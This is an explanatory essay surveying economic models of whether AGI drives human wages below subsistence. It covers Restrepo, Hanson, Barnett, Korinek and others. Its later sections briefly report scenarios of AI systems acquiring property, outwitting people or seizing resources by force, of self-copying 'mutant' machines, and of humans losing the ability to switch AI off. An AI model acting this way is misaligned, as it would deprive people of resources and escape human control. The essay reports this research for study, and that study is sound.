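Maxwell Tabarrok, another economics blogger, argued in two essays that AGI, which here means AI that can replace human workers in every task, would not make human labour worthless. The first essay relied on history. Workers have received 50–60% of national income for at least two hundred years, even though machines took over almost everything people did in 1800. Low-skilled workers' incomes also rose a great deal over the past three centuries, although growing populations and better transport brought them into competition with millions of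 people who were better than them at every job.

Many readers asked about the horses, so Tabarrok wrote a second essay, which relies on the idea of perfect substitutes. Two kinds of worker are perfect substitutes if one of the first kind replaces the same number of the second in every task. Tabarrok thinks engines and horses came close to this, because engines were about a hundred times better at everything horses did. AI, by contrast, might replace 1,000 programmers but only two economists. When workers differ in this way, adding more of one kind raises what the other can produce, because each can concentrate on what it is relatively best at.

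Tabarrok puts more weight on investment and new technology. More AI workers would make buildings and equipment more profitable to own, so investors would add more. People would then have better tools to work with and, unlike horses when tractors arrived, could use them. On reflection, he thought investment and technology explained most of the rise in low-skilled workers' incomes, and comparative advantage less than he had first claimed. He also expects the people who own AI to spend much of their new income on things that other people make.

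He accepts that higher wages are not guaranteed. People could produce more and still earn less, because AI could make their products so plentiful that prices fall by more than output rises. He thinks this is part of what happened to horses. A worse case would be fairly expensive robots of roughly human intelligence, which would replace many workers without making society much richer. He calls his argument plausible and supported by history, but not a mathematical deduction.

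Imperfect substitution doesn't guarantee a living wage either. The 10-watt machines in the earlier example were far from perfect substitutes for people, yet even the human economists couldn't earn enough to live on.

The historical record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because during those two centuries there was always important work that no machine could do. Investment can make up for a large increase in workers only if nothing else runs short. Tabarrok mentions that the good factory sites might all be taken, which would hold wages down even after investment had caught up with the number of workers.

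### Restrepo's model

A dollar an hour would buy a human doctor more than it does today, because cheap machines would also lower the price of much of what the doctor buys. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives the fullest account of how workers would fare. In it, Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes that AGI exists and that compute keeps growing without limit.

People and compute are the only two inputs in Restrepo's model, and either can do any kind of work. Replacing an hour of human work takes a finite amount of compute, though that amount may be very large. Restrepo assumes that enough compute could also make up for the human touch of a good therapist. Production has constant returns to scale, so doubling every kind of work doubles output.

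He divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing without bottleneck work, such as feeding and sheltering people, producing energy and advancing science. Unless people and machines do more and more of it, its price rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while everything else grows, and its price still won't rise without limit. He suggests that this includes crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

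In the long run, compute takes part in all the bottleneck work. Ricardo's theory allows for this, although it seems to require the two sides to specialise. In *We Wont Be Missed*, a set of slides on the paper, Restrepo asks what good a world with plenty of bread and no wine would be. If AI made only bread and people made only wine, the bread would pile up while the supply of wine stayed the same, and it would soon be worth moving some compute into wine. Like Freedonia, Restrepo's AI economy is large enough to make both goods and set the price.

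The wage then follows from what it would cost to replace the worker:

*W* = *A* × *CEU*

*A* is the output gained from one more unit of compute. *CEU*, or compute-equivalent units, is the compute needed to replace an hour of the worker's time in whichever of her tasks takes the most compute. If a unit of compute adds $2 of output and replacing a nurse for an hour takes ten units, she earns $20 an hour. Employers won't pay her more because compute would be cheaper, and competition for her work keeps them from paying less. People whose supplementary work nobody has automated earn less than *A* × *CEU*, because if they cost more, owners would use compute instead.

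The nurse still earns $20 an hour however much compute there is. Suppose the economy has a hundred workers like her, who together do as much work as 1,000 units of compute, and also has 1,000 units of actual compute. Output is $4,000 an hour, and the workers receive half of it, or $2,000. When compute grows to a million units, output passes $2 million an hour. The workers still receive $2,000, which is now about 0.1% of output.

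Labour's share therefore falls towards zero as compute grows. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations per second for a human brain and a possible 10⁵⁴ for all computers in the distant future. On those figures, eight billion brains would account for less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total. Labour's share would no longer hold at Tabarrok's steady 50–60%, even though the average wage would not have fallen.

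The model also bears on Smith's claim that the opportunity cost of AI rises without limit. Restrepo finds that while compute limits automation, its value falls as it becomes more plentiful, and settles at *A*. In a version where AI also does science, better technology keeps raising the value of both compute and human work, at a rate that depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With one plausible-looking set of numbers, compute grows by 20% a year, technology and wages by 10%, and output by 30%. Wages rise in this version because technology improves, but labour's share still goes to zero.

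### The zone without AI

Restrepo's most reassuring result is that the average wage never falls below its level before AGI. Suppose people each produced $30 an hour before AGI, and the average wage afterwards were $25. A small group with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce could work among themselves as people did before. The rest of the economy would lose $25 for each hour of their work, but the group would produce $30. A competitive economy would already have made any change that raised output, so the average wage can't be as low as $25.

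This zone without AI gives workers the kind of outside option that Ricardo's countries had. It also answers part of the copying objection, because a human doctor and a human baker who are each a fifth as productive as machines can still trade with each other on the old terms, whatever machine labor costs.

The guarantee applies to the average, so some workers can still lose. If algorithms are what limit automation, a worker's pay drops suddenly when AI learns the last task that only people with her skill could do. Restrepo also compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute at all, whereas today's wages already reflect decades of computer use. Thompson and colleagues consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" partly because they don't know whether going from today's partial automation to full automation would help.

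The model's treatment of land and energy matters more for the question of survival. Restrepo sometimes counts the energy that machines use as part of compute, but people in the model use none. The model also has no land, and food comes from work alone. Nothing that keeps people alive has a better use, so *R* is zero and no wage can fall below it. There is no subsistence cost either, so a worker whose skill takes little compute to replace could earn almost nothing without going hungry.

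Restrepo acknowledges that "the logic breaks down" if the economy also depends on other finite resources, because the zone without AI would have to compete for them with the AGI economy. The baker needs wheat, which grows on land that a data-centre owner may want. Thompson and colleagues add that the results would hold again only if AI replaced materials, space and energy as well as workers. According to a forecast from Epoch AI, it is highly plausible that fixed supplies of land and energy will push wages below subsistence in the long run.

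Restrepo thinks the danger is limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds in a footnote that even if it didn't, wages and rents taken together would still rise, and that people own land just as they own their labour. This is true of people as a group. But if wages fall from $80 to $30 while rents rise from $20 to $200, the total more than doubles, yet someone who owns no land loses over half her income, and food probably costs more.

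People retelling the argument can easily leave out its condition. In *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes Restrepo as saying that average wages are higher if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Lichtenberg later writes that workers as a group don't end up worse off, and the article doesn't mention land or energy.

### Smith's limits on data centres

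When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he complained that most people had taken him to mean that humans would definitely have good jobs however capable AI became. In a new introduction, he wrote that the economic danger is AI using up the land and energy people need. He suggested reading the essay as a case for some legal limit on data centres, though perhaps a looser one than the hard cap Senator Bernie Sanders wants.

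Smith developed this idea in August 2026 in *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, where he described the risk as humans becoming too expensive to sustain and gave two ways to guard against it. Governments could redistribute income from AI so that people can afford what they need, or reserve enough natural resources for people alone. He still opposed banning data centres. New York and Texas had recently paused construction, and he feared that wider bans would cut off the main source of American growth and that people would lose jobs and retirement savings.

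A limit of this kind would do more to keep living costs down than to keep human work valuable. Better algorithms would let the same data centres do more each year, so the price of an AI doctor-hour could still fall to $5. But the land and energy set aside for people would stay affordable if AI owners couldn't bid for them. People could then grow food, build houses and treat one another's illnesses much as they do now, which is what Restrepo's zone without AI requires.

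The limit would have to apply almost everywhere. Smith points out that when New York turns data centres away, they can go to Texas, because AI doesn't depend on where its computers are, and that the same holds between countries. The limit would also have to cover more than data centres. Newman's overlord wanted solar panels and mining robots as well as chips, and a cap on the electricity that data centres use wouldn't stop him from putting the panels and robots on farmland.

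## Growth models in which wages fall below subsistence

Restrepo's result that the average wage never falls depends on assuming an economy with no land and no shortage of energy. Other economists have built growth models (equations that track output, investment and wages over time) in which wages fall, sometimes below what a person needs to live on. The cause, speed and depth of the fall differ from model to model.

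### Wages that follow the price of computers

In 2001 the economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, took a standard growth model and changed it as little as possible to let machines do people's jobs. Output in his model is

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵅ × *K*ᵝ × *M*ᵞ

*L* is labour and *M* is ordinary computers, the kind that help people work. *K* is everything else investors can build up, including factories, roads and education, and *A* is the general level of technology. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Hanson sets α at 0.25, so 1% more labour raises output by about 0.25%. He sets β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02.

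He then adds machines that can replace a person entirely. If *H* is the number of human workers and *U* the number of machine workers,

*L* = *H* + *U*

An ordinary computer makes human work more valuable, while a machine worker adds to the supply of labour. Both cost *P* per unit.

The wage follows from what investors do. Suppose a machine worker costs $100,000, the interest rate is 5%, and computer prices halve every two years. The owner gives up $5,000 a year in interest, and the machine at first loses value at a rate of about $34,700 a year. Buying it makes sense only if it earns at least $39,700 a year. While people earn less than that, nobody builds machine workers, and wages rise with output per person, as they have in the past. Once wages reach that level, investors build machine workers and keep adding them until another one would earn no more than it costs. No employer will pay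 a person more than a machine for the same work. If *I* is the interest rate and *d* the rate at which computer prices fall, the wage from then on is

*w* = (*I* + *d*) × *P*

Hanson assumes that *I* and *d* stay constant, so the wage falls as fast as the price of computers. After ten years the machine costs $3,125 and the wage is about $1,240. Both have halved five times, which divides them by 32, so someone who starts on 32 times the subsistence cost is earning only that cost after ten years. Nothing in the model stops the wage from falling further. Hanson wrote that wages might well drop below human subsistence if machines cost less to keep going than people do.

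Output grows very fast in the meantime. Hanson assumes that the human population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%. His growth rates before and after machine workers arrive are

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

Before the change, falling computer prices affect only the 0.02 share belonging to ordinary computers. Afterwards they also affect labour's 0.25 share, because nearly all workers are now machines. The division allows for reinvestment, since extra output pays for more machines, which produce more output. The economy now doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Over ten years output grows about 90-fold, but the number of workers grows about 2,900-fold, so output per worker falls to about one thirty-second of its earlier level.

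Hanson tried several variations. In one, people with money want some services only from other people, perhaps for the status of having a human waiter. If labour's share of output drops from 25% to 5% and stays there, the economy still doubles every 27 months and human wages rise with it. At that rate, wages would return to their earlier level in five or six years. In another variation, people are better suited to some jobs than to others, and computers take over the easiest jobs first. Wages can then keep rising only if there is always another job where the human advantage is even larger. If that advantage has a limit, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices.

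Hanson defended such fast growth by citing a projection from past trends that the economy would switch to doubling every one or two years around 2025. When the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek revised their survey, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), in September 2025, they found that growth was not yet speeding up.

### More workers on the same land

In Hanson's model, wages fall because machines get cheaper. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a forecast published by Epoch AI in January 2025, they fall because land is limited. Matthew Barnett (2025) argues that a second Earth with the same people, machines and land would produce as much as the first, so doubling all three would double output. But land can't be doubled, and doubling only the workers and machines produces less than twice as much, which economists call decreasing returns to scale.

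Barnett gives the general formula without numbers. Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, which is *T*:

*Y* = *A* × *L*⁰·⁶ × *K*⁰·³ × *T*⁰·¹

The wage is 0.6 × *Y* ÷ *L*, and the rent of an acre is 0.1 × *Y* ÷ *T*. AGI counts as labour because it can do everything a person can. The table gives output, wages and rent as multiples of their starting levels.

| What changes | Output | Wage | Rent per acre |
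|---|---|---|---|
| Labour × 1,000 | 63 | 0.06 | 63 |
| Labour and capital × 1,000 | 501 | 0.50 | 501 |
| Labour and capital × 1,000, technology × 2 | 1,002 | 1.00 | 1,002 |
| Labour and capital × 1,000,000 | 251,000 | 0.25 | 251,000 |

The first row shows Barnett's short-run worry. The world's stock of computing power doubles every few years, while doubling America's railways would take enormous planning and many permits. If AI workers multiply before there is enough capital for them to work with, the wage falls to about a sixteenth of its old level. In the second row, capital has caught up and the wage has recovered to half. Doubling technology then returns the wage to its old level.

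The rent column matters to anyone who needs land to live on. In the second row, an hour's pay rents a thousandth as much land as before. The same is true in the third row, even though an hour's pay there buys as many of the economy's products as before.

With these exponents, wages hold steady if technology improves about a tenth as fast as labour and capital grow. If they grow by 20% a year, technology has to improve by about 2% a year. Barnett thinks technology could well improve faster than this for many years, even after AGI is in wide use, because AI would also do research. Similarly, after the Industrial Revolution, innovation began to outpace population growth, and wages rose well above subsistence for the first time.

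He doesn't think productivity growth can hold wages up forever, because physics limits how productive anything can become. Improving by only 1% a year for 30,000 years would raise productivity by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once productivity stops improving, each further increase in AI workers and capital lowers the wage.

With only human workers, wages would stop falling at subsistence, as in Ricardo's account. With AGI, a shrinking human population doesn't make labour scarce, so the wage can fall to the running cost of a machine, as it did with the 10-watt machines. Barnett expects machines to do more work per unit of energy than people, who tire, lose concentration and didn't evolve for office work.

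This mechanism is also slow. If land receives a tenth of income and technology doesn't improve, labour and capital must grow by a factor of about 10¹⁵ before the wage falls 32-fold. Even at Hanson's growth rate of 45% a year, that would take almost eighty years. The wage would fall faster if land's share of income rose as land grew scarcer, but this formula keeps the share fixed.

Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. The model contains no dates, so these odds are his own judgement. He made some allowance for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and a period in which nobody trusts AI to govern or manage. He also thinks physical limits are still far off, so the 20-year figure must rest more on the possibility that AI workers multiply faster than the factories and railways they need.

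### A collapse without land

Wages can collapse even in a model without land. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into small tasks that need different amounts of computing. In their model, machines can do every task up to some level of complexity, which rises over time. The economy needs all the tasks, so having plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of another.

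Automation raises wages at first, because workers leave the automated tasks to machines and concentrate on the remaining tasks, which limit output. But as fewer tasks remain, more people work on each one. Eventually there are more workers than the remaining tasks can use, and some return to work that machines also do. From then on, every worker earns only what a machine earns.

That point arrives when the automated share of tasks reaches

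*K* ÷ (*K* + *L*)

Here a unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one worker. With ten units of capital per worker, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Korinek and Suh use this case as an example, with tasks that are very poor substitutes for one another. Their formula gives these wages, as multiples of the wage before any automation:

| Share of tasks automated | Wage |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
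| 50% | 2.4 |
| 80% | 6.6 |
| 83% | 6.7 |
| 87% | 4.4 |
| 90% | 1.6 |
| 91% or more | 1.0 |

The wage falls by about 85% as the share of tasks machines can do rises from 83% to 91%, even though they still can't do the other 9%. Someone who looked only at the first 80% would conclude that automation is very good for workers.

More capital raises the threshold, so the outcome depends on whether investment keeps ahead of automation. In their main simulations, Korinek and Suh choose values that match labour's current share of income. With those values, if some tasks always remain too hard for machines, wages grow by 2% a year when the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year, but collapse when it shrinks by more than 18% a year. In a simulation where machines become able to do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five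 years, wages collapse after about three. Saving more can't prevent the collapse once machines can do everything. But if a burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks, wages collapse and then start to recover around the ninth year, when capital has caught up.

With the values used in the main simulations, wages collapse to about 36% of their starting level, not to zero, so someone on $60,000 would end up on about $21,000. Only people who now earn less than about 2.8 times the subsistence cost would fall below it.

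Even that figure has little support. Philip Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, calls the calculation misguided and reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular reason for doing it that way. The final wage depends on how much capital it takes to replace a person once machines can do everything, which can't be estimated from data on an economy where they can't. A modeller can rescale human productivity so that the equations fit the present economy exactly as well but give a final wage 16 times as high, or a sixteenth as high. Korinek accepts this point in his survey with Trammell. Wages may still rise and then fall, but how far they would fall is a guess.

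Korinek and Suh find that wages do worse when their model includes a scarce resource (land, minerals or energy) that earns 10% of income. In the scenario where wages would otherwise rise forever, they peak after about ten years, and after 25 years people are competing directly with machines. The scarcity makes each new machine less productive, so investors eventually stop adding capital while automation continues. The final wage is 0.14 in the model's units, compared with 0.5 without the scarce resource.

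### What makes wages rise or fall

Trammell and Korinek bring these results together in one framework. They find that automating production would almost certainly speed up growth and, as in Restrepo's model, push labour's share of income towards zero. Wages could rise or fall, because a tiny share of an enormous output may be more or less than workers get now.

How machines affect wages depends largely on how closely they can substitute for people. The table shows what happens to wages as machines keep growing in number and quality while nothing else changes. The last row, from Trammell, covers economies that become more productive as they grow, perhaps because a larger market lets people specialise more.

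| | Machines and people are close but imperfect substitutes | Machines and people are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Natural resources run short | Wages rise or fall | Wages fall towards zero |
| Nothing runs short | Wages rise quickly | Wages stagnate |
| Larger economies are more productive | Wages rise | Wages rise |

In the middle row, perfect replacements for people don't by themselves lower wages. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If a million people arrive with the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages dip until investors have built enough workplaces and tools, then recover. If the newcomers have different skills, existing workers gain as a group, although those who do the same jobs as the newcomers may lose.

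When natural resources run short and the substitution is imperfect, the answer depends on the elasticity of substitution. This measures how strongly employers switch between people and machines when their relative cost changes. At an elasticity of 20, a 1% rise in the cost of people compared with machines leads employers to use about 20% fewer people relative to machines. In Trammell and Korinek's model, wages keep rising as long as the elasticity is below

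1 ÷ (share of income that goes to natural resources)

They put that share at under 5%, so wages would fall only if the elasticity were above 20. At a share of 10%, the elasticity would have to be above 10.

The rule gives a much lower limit if ordinary capital is the input that fails to keep up. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) uses a production function in which AI combines with human labour, while factories and equipment enter separately. If factories and equipment earn a third of income and their quantity stays fixed, adding AI lowers wages once the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour exceeds 3. This is Barnett's short-run case again, in which wages fall even if machines are much less perfect substitutes for workers than his long-run case requires.

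Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour today is no higher than 1. This is somewhat reassuring about present machines, but it is weak evidence about AGI, which by definition could do the jobs that keep the elasticity low.

Technology can also lower wages by drawing investment away from the tools people use. Suppose a bakery has eight ovens for each baker, and ovens earn a third of its income. Robots that need no human help then become good enough to pay investors four times the return they get on ovens. The owners stop replacing ovens until there is only one per baker, when the return on ovens matches the return on robots. Each baker then produces half as much bread and earns half as much, even though land hasn't run short and robots can't bake. Trammell and Korinek call this labour-depleting technology. In this example, wages hold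 steady only if the technology that helps bakers improves at least half as fast as the robots.

Hanson's result also depends on which technology improves. His three exponents add up to only 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by about 71%. He assumed such strongly diminishing returns partly to keep his growth estimates conservative, but they make his wage estimate more pessimistic. In Trammell and Korinek's version of his model, doubling every input doubles output. This raises the return on capital, which makes a machine worker more expensive to own and lets people charge more for their work. Wages still fall if robots get cheaper much faster than technology improves in general. At Hanson's rates, and with equipment earning a third of income, wages would take about 33 years to fall 32-fold, instead of ten.

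### Replies to Barnett

Trammell posted his essay two weeks after Barnett's, and some readers took it as a rebuttal. He argued that people who ask why anyone would hire them when a robot could do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity often overlook how much that electricity would be worth. If nothing runs short as the economy grows, a kilowatt-hour that can do a person's job is worth a great deal, so the power company gets rich and the worker earns as much as before. Wages fall across the whole economy only if more robots leave each worker with less to work with, or if investment moves away from human work as it did in the bakery.

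But the worker could still go hungry if food becomes dearer along with electricity, as in the doctor example.

In the comments, Barnett said that Trammell's conditions for falling wages were almost exactly his own. Trammell agreed, but wanted more attention to the different uses of capital and to cases where machines and people still complement each other a little. They differ mostly on how likely the conditions are. When another reader asked why the two essays felt so different, Barnett replied that he thought the conditions fairly plausible, while Trammell said he was not taking a stand and gave no number. Trammell added that he might be the more pessimistic of the two about wages, because investment can move from tools for people to machines that work alone.

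A more hostile reply, *The future of humanity is in management*, came from Roots of Progress, a newsletter about technological progress. It questions Barnett's decision to count AI as extra labour, arguing that AI systems are machines that investors pay for, and that two centuries of adding machines have raised wages. It predicts that people will move up to managing AI workers, then to running companies staffed by them, and finally to acting as something like a board of directors for the economy.

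Calling AI capital doesn't show that wages will hold up. Hanson's machine workers are also capital, since investors buy them for the return, but human wages still fall because the machines do the same work as people. The essay's appeal to history has the same weakness as Tabarrok's, because in the past there was always work that no machine could do. Its stronger argument is that some jobs won't be automated for a long time, because customers want a person, the law requires one, or mistakes would be too damaging. In most of these models, enough such jobs would keep wages up. Management is a weaker example, since the essay later describes a hypothetical AI good enough to be chief executive.

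The essay also objects to Barnett's use of physical limits. It argues that a civilisation that had reached those limits would have colonised the galaxy and could meet every need instantly, so worrying about its wages makes no sense. It is fair to complain that this part of Barnett's argument is remote. But a rich civilisation can contain people who own nothing, and both the essay and Barnett rely on ownership or some other source of income to support everyone. Barnett is broadly optimistic about human welfare because he expects people to live on investments, government support and charity, although the essay complains that he leaves this until the end.

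### Savings, spending and rent

The models so far mostly assume that investors can pay for all these machines. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that part of the money comes from workers' savings. If automation cuts wages too soon, funds can run short before the machines earn enough to pay for more machines. They call the point at which automation can finance itself "breakaway". Korinek and Suh found that no amount of saving prevents a wage collapse after full automation, but Edhan and Hellman's argument implies that full automation might arrive late or stall before it is complete.

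Edhan and Hellman also find that adding AI workers lowers total labour income if they are close enough substitutes for people, and raises it otherwise. Near full automation, labour income can shrink mainly because jobs disappear, while pay in the surviving jobs holds steady or rises. If 100 people earn $50,000 each and later only ten have jobs, at $80,000, average pay among those employed has risen by 60% while total pay has fallen by 84%. Korinek and Suh find a similar split when workers differ in skill, with a shrinking group of stars earning more and more while most people's work loses its value. The average wage could therefore stay high long after most people could no longer live on what they earn.

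Whether a wage covers the subsistence cost also depends on rents. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy with one automated good and one good in fixed supply, such as land. In this model, rents depend on total spending on the automated good as well as on its price. Suppose each household spends $1,000 a month on things that AI makes, and their price halves. If households buy the same amount as before, each has $500 more to bid for housing, so rents rise and landowners collect much of the saving. If they buy three times as much, each spends $1,500 and has $500 less for housing, so rents fall.

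## A model of humans and machines living off the same fixed resources

In the models so far, people own the machines and keep whatever the machines earn. *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) drops that assumption and treats people and machines as two populations living off the same land. Both use up resources and supply work, and each population grows or shrinks according to how much it gets.

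Korinek set out the model in slides that state its results without proofs. He revised them later in 2018 and again in 2019. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) gives a fuller prose account of how such an economy might develop over time.

### Two populations on the same land

Economists normally count what people use up as consumption and what machines use up as investment. Korinek calls both absorption. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he says in the Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, and he sees the same economic function in each. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, Korinek (2019) counts investment as machine absorption. By that measure, machines absorbed 18% of American output in 2018, while humans consumed 68%.

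Each population has a subsistence requirement, the amount per head that keeps its numbers constant (*s*ₕ for people and *s*ₘ for machines). For people it covers food, shelter and raising enough children to replace their parents, and for machines it covers electricity, repairs and replacements. A population that gets less shrinks. In the 2019 version, people who receive 90% of their requirement lose a tenth of their numbers in each period, apart from ordinary population growth.

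In Korinek's simplest example there is one good, which both populations live on, and a fixed amount of land, *T*. Output is

*Y* = *T*ᵅ × (*A*ₕ*L*ₕ + *A*ₘ*L*ₘ)¹⁻ᵅ

*L*ₕ and *L*ₘ are the numbers of people and machines, and *A*ₕ and *A*ₘ are how much work each person and each machine does. The exponent α is land's share of income (in Hanson's model it was labour's). Machine work is added to human work, as Hanson also assumed, so enough machines can replace any number of people. Korinek kept this assumption in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) and saw no reason for labour to keep the special role it has had since the Industrial Revolution.

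Numbers are steady when the two populations together absorb exactly what they produce:

*s*ₕ*L*ₕ + *s*ₘ*L*ₘ = *Y*

The land can sustain many different combinations of people and machines. Korinek's "dynamic Malthusian frontier" consists of the efficient ones, where the land could not sustain more of one population without sustaining fewer of the other. The frontier runs from the largest human population the land can support to the largest machine population. Where an economy ends up on it depends on who owns the land.

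### When a machine earns its keep

With people alone, output per person exactly equals upkeep per person, *s*ₕ, because all output goes on upkeep. The land is crowded, so one more worker adds less than the average worker produces. With this formula, he adds 1 − α of the average, which is 70% if land's share, α, is 0.3. Wages then cover 70% of a person's upkeep, and rent covers the other 30%.

Now add one machine. It does *A*ₘ ÷ *A*ₕ times as much work as a person, so it adds (1 − α) × *s*ₕ × *A*ₘ ÷ *A*ₕ to output. If that is less than *s*ₘ, the machine uses up more than it produces. Rearranging, a human-only economy gains nothing from machines when

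(1 − α) × *A*ₘ ÷ *s*ₘ < *A*ₕ ÷ *s*ₕ

Work per unit of upkeep matters on both sides. If the land share is 0.3, human landowners should want machines only if a machine does at least 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43, times as much work per unit of upkeep as a person. This is the same test the owner applies in the horse example, with people as the owners and machines as the horses.

In an economy of machines alone, the same reasoning applies with the letters swapped. The machines gain nothing from people when

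(1 − α) × *A*ₕ ÷ *s*ₕ < *A*ₘ ÷ *s*ₘ

Machines that own the land do best without people if they produce more than 0.7 times as much work per unit of upkeep as people, so this can be true even when the machines are somewhat worse workers. Between 0.7 and 1.43, each population does best without the other, and there is no ratio at which both would gain from the other's presence.

This differs greatly from Ricardo's account of trade because the formula has only one good and adds human and machine work together, so neither party has a comparative advantage. The example shows what happens to the weaker party without comparative advantage, but not how much comparative advantage would help.

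### Machines ten times as good

Suppose machines do ten times as much work per unit of upkeep as people. The 10-watt machines in the earlier example would qualify, if energy were all they needed. Suppose also that the land can support a million people without machines, and that one machine costs as much to keep as one person. Korinek's formula then gives these steady states:

| | People | Machines | Share of a person's upkeep that a wage covers |
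|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 1 million | None | 70% |
| People own all the land | 31 million | 62 million | 10% |
| People and machines own half each | 24 million | 124 million | 8% |
| Machines own all the land | None | 215 million | 7% |

When people own all the land, they add machines until another one would produce only its own upkeep. A person does a tenth of a machine's work and needs as much upkeep, so a human wage covers 10% of human upkeep. Rent pays for the other 90%. Output is about 94 times what it was without machines, and landowners still receive 30% of it as rent.

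When machines own the land, they live on rent as well as wages, so their numbers keep growing until a machine's wage covers only 70% of its upkeep. A person could earn a tenth of that, or 7%, and would have no rent to make up the difference.

The model assumes that people turn extra income into extra children, but people in rich countries have not done this. If the human population stayed at a million and people owned all the land, each person's income would be about 28 times their upkeep. Almost all of that income would be rent, because wages would still cover only a tenth of a person's upkeep.

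At the human end of the frontier, every machine consumes exactly what it earns. Korinek points out that one can describe this economy as one where people own the machines or one where the machines are free but "broke". People have the same income under both descriptions, so freeing the machines would not lower that income as long as the machines acquired no land.

The opposite end, an economy where machines produce only for other machines, can also work. Korinek uses it to reject the idea that producers will always need human customers. In a more recent lecture, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, he borrows from Abraham Lincoln to describe an economy "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines".

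### The long-run result

Korinek then supposes that machine productivity keeps growing, and allows for many goods and other production functions. The slides state that the marginal product of human labour and the number of humans both go to zero unless at least one of three things is true:

1. People remain at the human end of the frontier, which means that machines hold no property.
2. Machines have no use for any of the fixed resources needed to make what people consume.
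3. Human labour is essential for making something that machines can't do without.

The simple example shows how the first of these works. It again uses a land share of 0.3 and starts with land that supports a million people.

| Machine's work per unit of upkeep (a person's is 1) | People supported if people own all the land | Share of upkeep their wages cover | Share a person could earn if machines own all the land |
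|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 1.3 million | 50% | 35% |
| 10 | 31 million | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 6.1 billion | 1% | 0.7% |

(Six billion people might not physically fit on land that once fed a million, but people in the example need only goods and no room to stand.)

Human work loses its value no matter who owns the land. So in this example, the first exception preserves the human population but not its wages, and people live on rent.

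The list of exceptions also looks incomplete given Korinek's later work with Trammell. By their rule, with a resource share of 0.3, wages keep rising as machines multiply if the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is below about 3.3. At an elasticity of 2, wages would rise even though human labour would not be essential, since machines could produce everything without people. The 2018 result therefore seems to hold only if machines are fairly close substitutes for people, as they are in the example. Even when wages rise, they would keep people alive only if the price of food did not rise faster.

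### If machines own nothing

Korinek's first exception requires more than people need, at least in the example. Half the land supports 24 million of them. When machines are ten times as productive, rents have risen so much that about 1.5% of the land would support the original million. People are in danger if their share of the land shrinks towards nothing faster than rents rise.

*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018), which presents a September 2018 version of the model, describes several ways that could happen. Machines might start out with some property, or they might accumulate it within the ordinary rules of a market by being more productive or more patient than people. They might also outwit people or take things by force. Korinek gives computer viruses as an example of programs that already take resources outside the market without needing to be conscious.

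He also regards high-technology companies as forerunners. They use large amounts of resources to maintain and improve themselves, and they accumulate wealth that their shareholders have little control over. The comparison is limited, because shareholders can sell their shares and buy food with the proceeds.

People could try to pass laws that let only humans own property. Korinek and Stiglitz think this could work while AI is not too much more intelligent than humans, since the people who enforce property rights have not always been the most intelligent, and humans could threaten to switch the computers off. If the gap grew too large, they say, humans would be like a two-year-old trying to assert property rights against adults.

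Legal ownership may also not be enough to control what machines do with resources. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Ely and Szentes in which a machine can make either goods for people or copies of itself. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than they should. If nobody can reliably tell them from the others, prices no longer direct resources to where they should go. A mutant machine in Korinek's economy could use more resources than its upkeep requires, even while its human owner still held legal title.

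If machines came to own everything, people might still live by taxing them. The closest later model, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), has a single AI entity that owns all the capital and spends part of the output on its own goals. Humans do no work and consume only what the government collects. In the simplest version, the best tax rate on the AI's capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, usually put at about 4% a year. Suppose that after the AI's spending, $100 of capital becomes $120 in a year. The tax takes $4.80 for people to live on and leaves $115.20, so the next year's revenue is 15% higher.

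This works out well for people because the model assumes that the government can collect the tax. The tax is a claim on the property of an entity that owns the whole economy, and it helps people only to the extent that the government can enforce it. Korinek and Lockwood also leave out land and subsistence, so people in their model can't starve, however little the tax raises.

### If machines use other resources

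The second exception would return people to the situation they were in before machines arrived. In the example, a million people would live on their own land, with wages covering 70% of their upkeep, while machines multiplied on resources that people had no use for. This is much the same as Restrepo's zone without AI.

Machines can raise the cost of keeping humans alive even if the two share only one resource. Suppose machines had no use for farmland but needed fresh water for cooling. Wheat needs water too, so bread would become more expensive even if humans kept every field.

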